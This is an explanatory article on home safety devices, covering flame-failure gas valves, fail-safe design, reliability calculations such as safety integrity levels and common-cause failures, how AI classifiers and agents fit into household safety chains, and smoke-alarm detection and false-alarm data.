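# Alarms, automatic cut-offs and emergency stops in AI-controlled home systems

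## How a home safety system works, from sensor to switch

A home safety system is a device, or group of connected devices, that detects a dangerous condition in a home and either warns the people there or removes the danger. Examples include smoke alarms, burglar alarms, the thermal cut-out in an electric heater and the sensor that reverses a closing garage door. Many of these devices contain no software. Artificial intelligence (AI) was added to this older equipment later, and now interprets camera images and sounds, turns spoken requests into commands for appliances, and steers household robots. The protective devices still follow principles that engineers developed for railways, factories and gas burners. A gas burner illustrates most of them.

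### A gas valve that needs a flame to stay open

Many existing gas fireplaces and storage water heaters keep a small flame, the pilot, burning constantly to light the main burner. If a draught blows the pilot out, unburnt gas can flow into the room and ignite. A flame-failure device prevents this.

The sensor in a gas pilot's safety device is a thermocouple, two different metals joined at one end. When the pilot flame heats that end and the other end stays cooler, the thermocouple generates about 25 to 30 millivolts (thousandths of a volt), according to BCcampus' *Describe Flame Detectors*, part of an open textbook for gas trainees in British Columbia. A small electromagnet inside the gas valve uses this voltage to hold the valve open against a spring. When the flame dies, the thermocouple cools and the current weakens until the spring overcomes the magnet and closes the valve. The device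 needs no battery, mains supply or program.

After a flame failure, the gas valve stays shut until a person reopens it. According to BCcampus' *Describe Pilot Thermocouple Systems*, the person turns the knob to "pilot", presses a reset button that holds the valve open, lights the pilot, and keeps pressing for about a minute until the thermocouple is warm enough to keep the valve open. Gas reaches the main burner only after the person releases the button.

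Most faults in this device close the valve. A loose connection, a worn-out thermocouple or a defective coil all weaken the magnet, and the household loses its hot water but is in no danger. The dangerous faults are a sticking valve and a weak spring, because the gas then keeps flowing with no flame. Fitters check for them by blowing out the pilot and measuring the voltage across the coil as it falls. The valve should close between 5 and 2 millivolts; if it is still open below 2, it is faulty.

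The device is also slow, since metal takes time to cool. For household-size appliances, the Canadian gas code allows 90 seconds for gases lighter than air, such as natural gas, but only 20 seconds for heavier ones such as propane, which can collect near the floor. For most appliances above 120 kilowatts, the code allows 4 seconds.

### Hazard, safe state and safety function

Most of the vocabulary for describing such a device comes from two publishers of international standards, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their joint guide, *Safety aspects* (2014), defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment. In the fireplace, the hazard is unburnt gas. The safe state is the condition a device should reach and hold when something goes wrong, which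 here means a closed valve.

ISO and IEC use "safe" to mean protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm. They advise against using it as a label because buyers may take it as a promise of no risk. The gas trade still calls a valve that shuts off both the pilot and the main burner "100% safe". A thermocouple detects a missing flame but not carbon monoxide from a flame that burns badly, so a house with that problem needs another device.

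A safety function is a complete chain of sensor, decision logic and switch that exists to prevent one named harm. SFS's *Sähkötekninen sanasto* (2023), a Finnish draft of the IEC's vocabulary for machine safety, describes a safety function as typically starting with the detection and evaluation of an event and ending with an output that makes part of the machine react. In the gas valve, the thermocouple detects the event. The evaluation is purely mechanical, with a magnet pulling against a spring whose stiffness sets the threshold. The valve then closes. The chain protects people only if every link works, so engineers estimate the chance of failure for the chain as a whole.

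The evaluation step is easier to see in newer appliances. Many light their pilot only when needed and detect it with a flame rod, a thin metal rod whose tip sits in the flame. A flame conducts a little electricity, so a current between the rod and the burner indicates that the flame is there. In early versions, carbon deposits could also conduct, so the circuit could register a flame that did not exist and keep the gas on. BCcampus describes a fix that applies alternating voltage between the rod and a burner surface at least four times as large. The size difference makes a real flame pass much more current in one direction than in the other. Carbon or damp passes the same current both ways, so the controller treats that signal as a flame failure and shuts off the gas.

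Engineers call this property fail-safe: a fault or loss of power leads to the safe state. *Fail-safe Systems*, an overview from the engineering society IEEE, traces the idea to railway signalling in the late nineteenth century, where a broken wire or failed relay made a signal show "stop". The overview also distinguishes fail-safe design from redundancy. A second copy of a part makes failure less likely, but it does not determine what happens if both copies fail. No device is fail-safe against every fault, as the sticking gas valve shows, so it is useful to ask which faults lead a particular product to its safe state.

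The safety function is also separate from the ordinary controls. In the combination valve that BCcampus describes, gas must pass through the safety valve before it reaches anything else. If the pilot is out, no gas flows even when the thermostat calls for heat. This is true whether a dial, a phone app or an AI system operates the thermostat.

### Alarm, automatic cut-off and emergency stop

The gas valve is an automatic cut-off, a device that shuts off power or fuel, or stops motion, without waiting for a person. An alarm signals a person to act but does not itself remove the hazard. An emergency stop is a control that a person uses to halt a machine immediately, overriding its other commands.

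| | What detects the danger | Who or what acts | What sets the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | A sensor | A person | How long people have between the signal and the harm |
| Automatic cut-off | A sensor | The device | How fast the hazard grows |
| Emergency stop | A person | A person starts the stop; the machine completes it | How fast someone can notice the danger and reach the control |

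In industrial engineering, an alarm must indicate something abnormal and require a timely response, according to the definition that the safety consultancy exida quotes in *Alarm Management*. A phone message that the laundry has finished does neither, so it isn't an alarm in this sense. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), adds in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out.

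When a plant counts an alarm as protection against a major accident, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* includes the operator's response in the safety function, along with the sensor, the sounder and the valve or switch the operator then uses. For a smoke alarm, the equivalent last steps are people waking up, understanding the noise and getting out. They may have less than two minutes to do this once the alarm sounds, according to the U.S. Fire Administration's *Home fire escape plans*.

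A chemical plant can train its operators to respond to alarms, but a home's residents may be asleep, very young or out. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes 1997 advice from HSE that even in industry, the ultimate safety of a plant should not rely on someone answering a control-system alarm. This advice seems to apply even more strongly to homes, at least where a cut-off can remove the danger. Often it can't. No switch removes the smoke from a burning sofa, for example, so residents have to rely on the alarm and on being able to escape.

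An emergency stop depends on people even more, because a person has to notice the danger as well as act on it. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the standard for this control, requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop, and that the control work at all times and in every operating mode. The stop then holds until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine. The standard also requires a design that lets people press the button without first having to think through the consequences. The designer must therefore decide in advance how the machine comes to rest, including whether its power goes off immediately or only after a controlled slowdown.

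ISO treats an emergency stop as an addition to other safeguards, for situations nobody foresaw, and does not accept it as a substitute for them. Under ISO/IEC's fixed order for the other measures, the designer first tries to remove the hazard (an electric hob has no gas to leak), then adds guards and protective devices such as cut-offs, and only then relies on information for the user. They use this order because devices can fail or people can defeat them, and people may not follow instructions. An alarm has both weaknesses to some degree, because the device has to work and then somebody has to respond.

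### Why a heater and a smoke alarm need opposite responses to a fault

For much machinery, the safe state is "off". *Fault tolerance*, from the German safety-controls maker Pilz, describes removing power as the standard choice in today's control systems, but warns that a hard stop can create hazards of its own. A protection system may cut the power to a motor, but it may instead have to open a valve to relieve pressure, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on safety at work. This is why the definition of *fail-safe* (2015) in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, includes a note that the safe conditions should be defined for the particular application.

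An electric heater with a broken temperature sensor should switch off, because the heater itself is the source of the hazard. A cold room is usually a nuisance, whereas a heater running without control can start a fire. A smoke alarm guards against hazards elsewhere, so if it switches itself off after a fault, the household loses that protection and probably doesn't know it. Hunt (2020), writing for the standards organisation ASTM, gives the example of a connected detector that goes into standby after a software update, with no sign to the owner that it has stopped monitoring. A faulty alarm should keep detecting if it can, for example on a backup battery, and otherwise make the fault obvious.

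A fail-operational device keeps its essential function running after a fault. A fail-secure lock stays locked from the outside when it loses power, whereas a fail-safe lock unlocks. The choice between them depends on whether the greater worry is an intruder or a trapped resident.

Under ISO/IEC's *Information Technology* (2001), a set of guidelines for home control systems, the committees that write product standards should define each product's safe state and its default action when it loses the network. After a fault, a device should remain safe for its user but need not work fully. This is adequate for a heater but too weak for a smoke alarm, unless the alarm's own product standard requires more.

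### Three roles for AI in a home

In a house, AI can classify sensor data, choose commands for devices, and move a robot's body. Each of these jobs relates to the safety chain differently, and so do the mistakes AI can make in it.

A classifier is software that sorts signals into categories, usually after training on many examples. It might distinguish smoke from steam, breaking glass from a dropped plate, or a resident from a stranger. If an alarm or cut-off depends on the result, the classifier is part of the safety function. If it misses a real danger, nothing reacts, even if the siren and switch work perfectly. If it reports a danger that isn't there, the alarm sounds or the heating stops for no reason. In machine safety, SFS list classification as a possible step in detection and define "decision probability" as the probability that a sensor's decision is correct. But they exclude complex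 electronics, including ordinary microprocessors, from the "well-tried components" that designers may trust because of past use or proven principles. It would be odd to hold a neural network to a looser standard, since its behaviour comes from training rather than written rules.

An AI assistant chooses commands. When it hears "warm up the kitchen", for example, it decides which devices to switch on. Harm can occur at this stage even when every device works correctly. Hunt describes an owner who forgets a dish towel on the stove and then turns the stove on from a phone. The stove obeys a valid command, and the towel may catch fire in an empty house. An assistant could send the same command after mishearing a request, or because it has no information about the towel. It could also unlock the wrong door or silence an alarm. The assistant is normally not part of the safety function, but its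 mistakes create situations in which the safety function has to work. The 2001 ISO/IEC guidelines suggested measures to keep a home control system from interfering with the safety of the devices connected to it. These measures are limited because each safety function covers only the harm specified for it, so a cut-out that protects the stove from overheating will not detect a towel.

A moving robot's weight and force create additional risks. If it misjudges a distance, it can strike or crush someone, drop a hot pan, or fall. An alarm often comes too late to help, so the protection has to be automatic or built into the machine, for instance through low weight and weak motors. Cutting the power isn't always safe, because a robot that balances on two legs needs power to stay upright.

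One product may do the sensing, deciding and acting, in which case an error in one step can affect the next. For example, a robot that mistakes a sleeping cat for a cushion may decide to tidy it away, then carry out the movement without error.

The systems that choose commands are increasingly language models, which are AI systems trained on text that can interpret requests and issue commands to software or devices. Many of these are general-purpose AI, which people can use for many tasks, including some the developer did not foresee. When such a system takes a series of actions toward a goal with little human direction, it is called an agent. An agent asked to get the house ready for guests might turn up the heating, start the oven and unlock the front door. If someone stops the agent halfway through the job, the oven is still on and the door is still unlocked, so turning off the AI does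 not necessarily leave the house in a safe state.

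## How reliable a safety function must be, and how engineers calculate it

If an AI agent leaves an oven on, the household may depend on the oven's thermal cut-out, which can also fail. Industrial engineers accept that every safety function fails sometimes. They decide how often it may fail, based on the harm that could result, and then calculate whether a design meets that target.

Three standards contain most of the method. IEC 61508, first published in 1998, covers electrical and programmable safety systems in general. IEC 61511 applies it to process plants such as refineries, and ISO 13849-1 covers the control systems of machines. Household appliances mostly follow product standards that have their own classes for safety software, but the same arithmetic applies to any device that acts only when a danger arises.

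### From a hazard to a target

Engineers first identify a hazard and estimate how often it would cause harm if nothing intervened. They compare this rate with the rate they are willing to accept, and use one or more safety functions to reduce it to that level.

Suppose an electric heater's thermostat sticks in the "on" position once in 20 years on average, and each time the heater would start a fire unless an automatic cut-out stopped it. If the designers accept one such fire in 4,000 years of use, the cut-out may fail in only one of every 200 of these events. Its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed, must therefore be no more than 0.005.

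Someone has to choose the figure of 4,000 years, because no calculation can supply it. With a million heaters in use, it means accepting 250 fires a year. According to *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), authorities, companies or society decide what risk is acceptable, depending on the sector.

The standards sort reliability targets into bands called safety integrity levels (SILs). *SIL Calculations* (2024), training material from the 61508 Association, an industry group, gives the bands for safety functions that act on demand. PR electronics, a Danish manufacturer, lists the hourly equivalents. ISO 13849-1 instead uses performance levels (PLs) from a to e, which Lundteigen's *Machine Safety* (2026) matches to the SILs.

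| SIL | Average probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces the risk | Dangerous failures per hour | Matching PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b, c |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | none |

The boundary between PL b and PL c is 3 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour. PL a, which covers 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, has no matching SIL. The heater's target of 0.005 falls in SIL 2.

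Engineers use the probability of failure per demand when a safety function has to act no more than once a year. If it has to act more often, they use the rate of dangerous failures per hour, because a dangerous fault then leads to an accident soon after it arises. ISO 13849-1 covers only the second case.

Machine designers often use a decision tree instead of calculating frequencies. Lundteigen gives the example of a circular saw whose blade must stop when someone opens the door. The blade could kill, and the operator opens the door regularly to clear out shavings, but can see the blade and has room to step back. Under these conditions, the tree in ISO 13849-1 gives PL d. IEC 62061, a related machine standard, assigns points for similar factors and gives the matching level, SIL 2. If the operator could hardly avoid the blade, the tree would give PL e. Avoiding harm seems likely to be harder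 in a home, where the person near the machine may be a small child.

### Hidden faults and the time between tests

A cut-out rarely has to operate. If its contacts have welded together, the heater still works normally, and nobody notices the fault until the heater overheats. Engineers therefore concentrate on dangerous undetected faults, which disable the safety function without showing any sign in normal use. They look for these faults with a proof test, in which they make the device operate and repair it if it fails.

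Suppose a device works perfectly just after a test, and dangerous undetected faults then arise at a constant rate λ. After a time t, the probability that it has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt while λt is small. The probability climbs in almost a straight line, from zero after one test to λT just before the next, where T is the test interval. The definitions that the IEC uses for machinery describe the resulting graph as a saw-tooth curve. Since the danger may come at any point in the interval, engineers take the average height of the line, which is half its maximum:

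average probability of failure on demand = λT/2

If the cut-out has a λ of one in a million per hour, and someone tests it every 8,760 hours (one year), the average is 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0044. This meets the heater's target of 0.005. If nobody tests the same cut-out during a ten-year life, T is 87,600 hours and the average rises to about 0.044, almost nine times the target.

A failure rate of one in a million per hour corresponds to an average of 114 years between failures. Even at that rate, more than 8% of untested cut-outs would have a hidden fault by the end of a heater's ten-year life.

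The rate of dangerous failure can also depend heavily on how often a component operates. Lundteigen gives the example of a type of contactor (a heavy-duty relay) of which 10% fail dangerously within two million operations. If the contactor switches once a day, the formula in ISO 13849-1 gives an average of about 55,000 years to a dangerous failure. If it switches once a minute for 16 hours a day, the average falls to 57 years. An AI controller that turns a heater on and off more often to save energy could therefore wear out its relays sooner.

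Tests also miss some faults. The 61508 Association gives the example of a shut-off valve whose tests cover everything except internal leakage, which accounts for 15% of its failures. Those faults can stay hidden until someone replaces the valve. If the yearly test of the heater's cut-out found only 85% of dangerous faults, the cut-out's average probability of failing on demand over ten years would be about 0.010 instead of 0.0044, and it would miss its target. An alarm's test button also misses sensor faults if it sounds the siren without checking the sensor.

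### Why a second device helps less than expected

A designer could add a second cut-out, wired so that either one can switch off the heater. The protection is then lost only if both fail. If their faults were independent, the probability that both had failed after time t would be (λt)², and its average over the interval would be (λT)²/3. For two cut-outs that go untested for ten years, this gives about 0.0026. Squaring the single device's average of 0.044 would give only 0.0019, which is too low because the two devices age together and are most likely to both be broken near the end of the interval.

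Real faults are not completely independent. A common-cause failure is one event that disables several supposedly separate protections. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, gives the example of two shut-off valves that both fail to close because they have the same type of undersized actuator. Engineers represent this with a factor β, the share of dangerous faults that strike both devices together. The rest, 1 − β, strike them separately:

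average probability of failure on demand = ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

This is a simplified form of the IEC 61508 formula, leaving out repair time. With β at 10% and no tests for ten years, the separate faults contribute about 0.0021 and the shared ones 0.0044. The total is about 0.0065, two-thirds of it from shared causes. The second cut-out makes the protection nearly seven times better, compared with 17 times if all the faults were independent.

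| Heater protection over ten years | Average probability of failure on demand | Fires per year among a million heaters |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-out, never tested | 0.044 | 2,200 |
| One cut-out, yearly test that finds 85% of faults | 0.010 | 510 |
| One cut-out, yearly test that finds every fault | 0.0044 | 220 |
| Two cut-outs, never tested, 10% shared causes | 0.0065 | 320 |
| Two cut-outs, tested yearly, 10% shared causes | 0.0005 | 23 |

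These figures come from the invented heater, in which every uncontrolled overheating starts a fire, so only their relative sizes matter. One cut-out with a thorough yearly test is safer than two that nobody tests. When two cut-outs are tested yearly, failures with a shared cause account for about 95% of the remaining fire risk, so a third identical cut-out would add very little protection.

Few people test the safety devices in their homes, and they usually couldn't test a thermal cut-out, since a real test means overheating the appliance. Product designers therefore have to compensate. They can make the device check itself. If automatic checks found 90% of dangerous faults and switched the heater off each time, λ for the hidden faults would fall by a factor of ten. A single cut-out's average probability of failure on demand over ten years would then be 0.0044 without owner testing, the same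 as with a perfect yearly test. Designers can also use a fail-safe circuit, such as a relay that needs current to keep the heater on, and set a replacement date to limit how long a hidden fault can last.

The 10% for shared causes is an assumption, and so is β in most real calculations. The 61508 Association observes that engineers typically take the most conservative values without a proper evaluation. A better estimate starts from what the devices have in common. Lundteigen's list includes identical parts, the same temperature or humidity, the same maintenance staff and similar software logic. Two cameras that run the same fire-recognition model share at least the software logic, so if one misses a kind of smoke, the other may well miss it too.

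ISO 13849-1 turns this assessment into a score, with a minimum of 65 points for a two-channel design. In *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System*, Wen and Tan (2026) tried to meet this minimum on a single computer chip. They ran the same safety function on two different types of processor, with separately written code and separate contacts on the stop button, and each processor checked the other's results. They scored the design at 80 points and estimated that it reached PL d. But their prototype only switched indicator lamps, so the rating does not cover the brakes or motor switches that would have to stop a real vehicle.

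### Adding up the whole chain

Engineers calculate how likely each subsystem of a safety function is to fail, then add the results. The 61508 Association does this for a pipeline protection system with three pressure sensors, a controller and two shut-off valves. The system acts when two of the three sensors detect high pressure, and either valve can stop the flow.

With a yearly test, the sensors contribute 0.000236, the controller 0.0000019 and the valves 0.00105. The total is 0.00129, so the system reduces the risk by a factor of 777. The valves account for about 80% of the total and the controller for less than 0.2%. When the Association applies a higher common-cause share to the sensors and allows for imperfect tests, the factor drops to 295, still within SIL 2.

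In a chain like this, a better controller would make almost no difference. The same is probably true of many home devices, where a simple relay or valve has to carry out the controller's decision. An AI system might detect an overheating appliance sooner than a thermostat, but it can't switch the appliance off through a relay whose contacts have welded shut.

For machines, engineers add hourly failure rates in the same way. Siemens divides a safety chain into detection, evaluation and reaction, and has published a reference calculation for an emergency stop. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reproduces its figures. The detection part is the stop button and its wiring, the evaluation part is a safety controller with its input and output modules, and the reaction part is two monitored contactors, either of which can cut the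 power.

| Part of the chain | Dangerous failures per hour, ISO 13849-1 | Dangerous failures per hour, IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.906 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.119 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Evaluation | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 12.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

Both totals meet the highest level in their respective standards, PL e and SIL 3. The higher total corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 9,000 years of continuous operation. The two methods' results differ by a factor of five for the same pair of contactors and by a factor of eight for detection, so only the order of magnitude can be relied on much. The calculation begins at the button, so it omits the chance that nobody sees the danger or reaches the button in time. In a home, that chance is likely to be far greater than a few in a billion.

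The ISO 13849-1 total is low enough for SIL 4's hourly band, but the machine standards do not include that level. Lundteigen suggests that a likely reason is how much people are involved with machines. SIL 4 would allow at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, or more than 11,000 years, and people make mistakes in design, operation and maintenance far more often than that.

### When engineers may multiply probabilities

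Most serious hazards have more than one protection, which engineers call layers of protection. IEC 61511 lets them count several layers towards one target. If the heater's cut-out fails in 0.0044 of cases and the smoke alarm fails to get everyone out in 0.1 of fires, multiplying the two gives a 0.00044 chance that both fail. If the thermostat sticks once every 20 years, people would be caught in a fire about once in 46,000 years.

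This calculation is valid only if the layers fail independently. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, requires that a layer have no potential for a common-cause failure with any other layer that the engineers count. A layer must also address one particular hazardous event, work dependably, and allow regular checks of its protective function. The smoke alarm, for example, is a layer against death in a fire but not against the fire itself, so engineers cannot count it toward the target of one fire in 4,000 years.

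Engineers who ignore shared causes will underestimate how often protective layers fail together. If two layers each fail once in 100 demands and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10,000 demands. If 10% of their failures come from shared causes, they fail together at least once in 1,000.

In a connected home, it is easy to overlook that several protections depend on the same part. A household might have a heater that switches off when it gets too hot, an app that sends a warning and an assistant that can shut the heater down remotely. If all three rely on one temperature sensor, a fault in that sensor disables them all, so they count as a single layer against that fault. A shared hub, power supply or internet account has the same effect. The event that creates the danger can also damage the protection. For instance, a power surge that welds the thermostat's contacts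 may also weld those of the cut-out. A bimetal cut-out, which bends when hot and opens its own contacts, does not depend on the shared sensor or software, but a surge could still weld those contacts.

### Software errors and other systematic faults

The λ in these formulas is the rate of random hardware failures, which result from processes such as wear, corrosion and fatigue. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but a large number of similar relays will fail at a fairly stable rate.

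A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design, manufacture, installation or use of a device, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. Lundteigen gives the example of a smoke detector installed in the wrong place, which may work perfectly and still never detect smoke. All software errors are systematic, since programs do not wear out.

A heater's program might ignore the overheating sensor if someone changes the timer while the clocks are going back an hour. Every heater of this model has the fault from the day it leaves the factory, and the fault does not become more likely with age, so λT/2 does not apply to it. The chance of an accident depends on how often people create that exact condition. A second copy of the program would fail at the same moment, and a yearly test would miss the fault unless the tester tried this combination. Once the manufacturer corrects the program,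 the fault is permanently removed.

A manufacturer can't reliably measure software's rate of dangerous failures just by running it for many hours. To show with 95% confidence that it has fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours, the threshold for SIL 3, the manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without one. A million connected heaters would accumulate that in 30 hours, but nearly all of those hours would be ordinary operation in one season, with hardly any overheating and no clock change. The next software update could also introduce a new fault. The IEC's definitions note that resistance to systematic failures usually can't be quantified precisely.

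The standards require developers to specify the safety function in detail, review and test the software in stages, control every change and keep records, with stricter rules at higher levels. According to *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German accident insurers' association (DGUV), the standard's latest edition also requires a written plan for preventing systematic failures. A SIL or PL therefore combines a calculated figure for hardware with evidence that the developers followed a careful process. The process should reduce errors, but nobody can say by how much for a particular product.

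Manufacturers usually leave systematic faults out of their failure rates because they do not know how customers will install and use the product. Lundteigen expects these faults to be the largest contributor to failures once equipment is in operation, and says that engineers commonly include them in rates from field experience because repairs often leave the underlying cause in place. If Lundteigen is right, a result such as 0.0044 from a manufacturer's data sheet is probably too low, and failure records from real homes would be a better guide.

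Partly for this reason, a low calculated rate isn't always enough. In Lundteigen's saw, the contactor that switches once a day averages 55,000 years to a dangerous failure, but IEC 62061 still requires a design that tolerates the failure of one contactor, because too small a share of the contactor's possible failures is safe or detectable. ISO 13849-1 would accept a single contactor with regular automatic checks.

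Engineers had similar worries about software in general when programmable controllers spread in the 1980s. Many safety specialists preferred hard-wired relays, Lundteigen recounts, because they thought that software was harder to understand and verify, that its faults could stay hidden until unusual conditions triggered them, and that changes could easily add new faults. IEC 61508 grew out of the effort to answer those objections through disciplined development.

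Those objections apply more strongly to a trained AI model, even though its error rate can be measured. A classifier that misses 1% of the fires in a set of test videos has a probability of failure on demand of 0.01 only for fires and rooms like those in the videos. If it misses a fire because of the camera's angle or the room's lighting, it will probably miss the next one in that room too. According to DGUV, the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 contains no specific requirements for AI software.

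## Smoke and burglar alarms, and the cost of false alarms

Developers could make a fire-recognition model miss fewer fires by having it trigger the alarm on weaker evidence, but steam and birthday candles would then trigger it more often too. Alarms without AI have the same problem. Their sensors measure something that usually comes with the danger, such as particles in the air or movement in a room, and the alarm sounds when the reading passes a threshold. Harmless events can also pass the threshold, and in most homes they are far more common than fires or burglaries.

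### How smoke alarms detect smoke

Most home smoke alarms use either an ionisation sensor or a photoelectric sensor. An ionisation alarm contains a little radioactive material, usually americium-241, which charges the air in a small chamber so that a weak current flows between two plates. As IEEE's *Smoke detectors* explains, smoke particles attach to the charged molecules and reduce the current, which triggers the alarm. A photoelectric alarm contains a light source and a light sensor, set at an angle so that the beam normally misses the sensor. Smoke scatters light onto the sensor, and the alarm sounds when enough light reaches it.

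The US government's measurement institute, NIST (2008), compared ionisation and photoelectric smoke alarms in 36 fire tests in real homes. Ionisation alarms reacted earlier to flaming fires, and photoelectric alarms to smouldering ones. Either type generally gave people enough time to escape if there was an alarm on every floor. But flaming fires made conditions unsurvivable after 3 minutes on average, compared with 17 minutes in similar tests in 1975. NIST used different survival criteria this time, which may explain part of the change, but the fires also grew much faster.

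Cooking produces particles too. In the same project, ionisation alarms tended to sound early in some cooking, before there was noticeable smoke.

### What happens when the threshold moves

Engineers measure smoke by how much light it blocks over a given distance. Suppose that the smoke near an alarm blocks 1% of the light per foot during ordinary cooking, on average, and 2% two minutes into a fire. Individual readings vary around these averages in a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. The manufacturer can then choose among thresholds such as these:

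| Threshold (light blocked per foot) | Cooking sessions that set off the alarm | Fires with no alarm after two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 31% | 2% |
| 1.5% | 11% | 11% |
| 1.8% | 2% | 31% |

The figures are invented. Most of the fires in the last column would set off the alarm later, as the smoke thickened, but with only three minutes to escape, a late alarm may be little better than none. Moving the threshold always makes one of the two errors more common. To reduce both, the manufacturer has to make cooking and fires easier to tell apart, by using a better sensor or combining several sensors.

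Since mid-2024, the US standard for smoke alarms, UL 217, has required new alarms to detect both flaming and smouldering polyurethane foam, the usual filling of modern sofas. They must also stay silent while two hamburgers cook under a grill, at least until the smoke blocks more than 1.5% of the light per foot. According to NIST's *New Smoke Alarms Are Better at Detecting Fires*, none of the 45 older models NIST tested in 2016 could have met the new standard.

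*Smoke Alarm Messages for Fire Safety Professionals* (2024), from the research arm of the UL family of safety organisations, predicts that the new generation of smoke alarms will "greatly reduce" nuisance alarms from cooking. It says they may use several sensors, with software that compares features such as particle size and gas concentration.

Kitchen tests have not confirmed this prediction so far. For *Performance of New Smoke Alarms and Aerosol Measurements*, Mensch, Veley and Cleary (2024) cooked ten dishes in a small mock kitchen, each six times with the extractor hood off and six times with it on. Twelve alarms, including four new models and six older ones, hung from the ceiling about 1.9 metres from the front of the cooker. The table gives the share of tests in which the alarms sounded.

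| Alarm type | All dishes, hood off | All dishes, hood on | Fried bacon, hood off | Dark toast, hood off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models | 31% | 8% | 83% | 50% |
| Older ionisation | 43% | 9% | 92% | 100% |
| Older photoelectric | 12% | 8% | 75% | 0% |
| Older, both sensors | 21% | 12% | 67% | 58% |

The new models varied a lot, from 17% to 52% with the hood off, so the average is a poor guide to any one product. As a group they did slightly better than the older ionisation alarms and worse than the photoelectric ones. If they detect fires better, as the standard requires, this is still progress, because a more sensitive alarm would normally go off more often during cooking. But turning on the extractor hood made a bigger difference than replacing an old alarm with a new one.

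Alarms further from the cooker also sounded less often. With the hood off, one unit of an older model sounded in 32% of the tests, while two units of the same model nearer the cooker sounded in 83% and 93%. Moving an alarm away from the kitchen, like raising its threshold, reduces false alarms but can delay the warning of a real fire. Cleary and Chernovsky (2013), in *Smoke Alarm Performance*, found that alarms at the furthest position they tried might leave people less than two minutes to get out.

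### How many alarms work

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission paid for home visits in which interviewers surveyed 1,060 households, nearly all between 2021 and early 2024, and tested 1,314 alarms. According to its *Survey on Use and Functionality of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms* (2024), 99% of households had a smoke alarm, but only 84% had at least one working smoke or carbon monoxide alarm. Only 49% had a working carbon monoxide alarm. Of the alarms tested, 9% were beyond repair and another 13% had a flat or missing battery.

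Few residents would have noticed a broken alarm. A third of households with smoke alarms never tested them, and 16% of households that believed all their alarms worked had at least one that didn't. The true figures may be worse than the survey suggests, because only 6.9% of the households the interviewers tried to reach took part, and people who let a stranger in to test their alarms may well take more care of them than average.

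In the year before the interview, 42% of households with smoke alarms had one go off without a fire, and 77% of those blamed cooking. 3% had an accidental fire, and the alarm alerted about half of them. Roughly 26 times as many households had a nuisance alarm as were warned of a real fire.

Some of these nuisance alarms are useful. *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* (Ahrens, 2019), a National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) report, describes a 2010 poll that asked people about the last time their alarm sounded. Only 5% said it had alerted them to a real fire, but 22% said it had warned them of something that could have become one. Fire statistics leave out fires prevented this way, such as when somebody takes a pan off the heat in time.

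The CPSC survey offers little evidence for the plausible claim, often made by safety organisations, that people disable alarms because of cooking. Only twelve households said they had disconnected a smoke alarm. Four of them called it a nuisance, and five said it had stopped working. Another nine had removed batteries, four of them because the alarm would not stop beeping or chirping. A chirp usually means the battery is low, so a signal meant to keep the alarm working sometimes leads people to disable it.

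Smoke alarms operated in 88% of the reported US home fires from 2012 to 2016 that were large enough to trigger them, according to Ahrens. Their probability of failure on demand was therefore about 0.12, too high even for SIL 1, the least demanding band in industrial safety. Missing or disconnected batteries accounted for 43% of the failures, dead batteries for 25%, and defective units for only 5%. Mains-powered alarms operated in 94% of fires, and battery-only alarms in 81%. The figure for battery-only alarms rose to 85% for 2018 to 2022, according to *Fall back, spring into fire safety*, a fire-safety page from Chatham County, Georgia.

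Long-life batteries haven't solved the problem. Ahrens reports that Dallas firefighters revisited homes where the city had installed alarms with lithium batteries, which can last ten years. After two years 84% of the alarms were in place and working, after four years 55%, and after ten years 22%. Many had disappeared. In a similar programme in five states, more than two-thirds of the remaining alarms had ordinary batteries after eight to ten years, because most of the alarms had battery compartments that residents could open.

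### Why lower death rates do not prove that alarms save lives

The NFPA's 2024 report found that working smoke alarms reduce the risk of dying in a home fire by 60%, according to Firehouse's *Latest U.S. Smoke Alarm Data Reinforces Critical Importance of Fire Prevention Week* (2024). The figure compares deaths per 1,000 reported fires in homes with and without working alarms. Chatham County reports that 43% of home fire deaths in 2018 to 2022 occurred in properties with no smoke alarm and 16% in properties where the alarm failed. Ahrens' figures for 2012 to 2016 were similar, with 12.3 deaths per 1,000 fires without a working alarm and 5.7 with one, which is 54% lower.

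These rates depend on which fires people report. Some alarms automatically alert a monitoring service, so firefighters often attend very small fires. Suppose two groups of homes each have 1,000 serious fires and 12 deaths, and the group with alarms also reports 1,000 trivial fires in which nobody dies. The death rate is then 12 per 1,000 reported fires without alarms and 6 with them, so the alarms appear to halve the risk even though they saved nobody.

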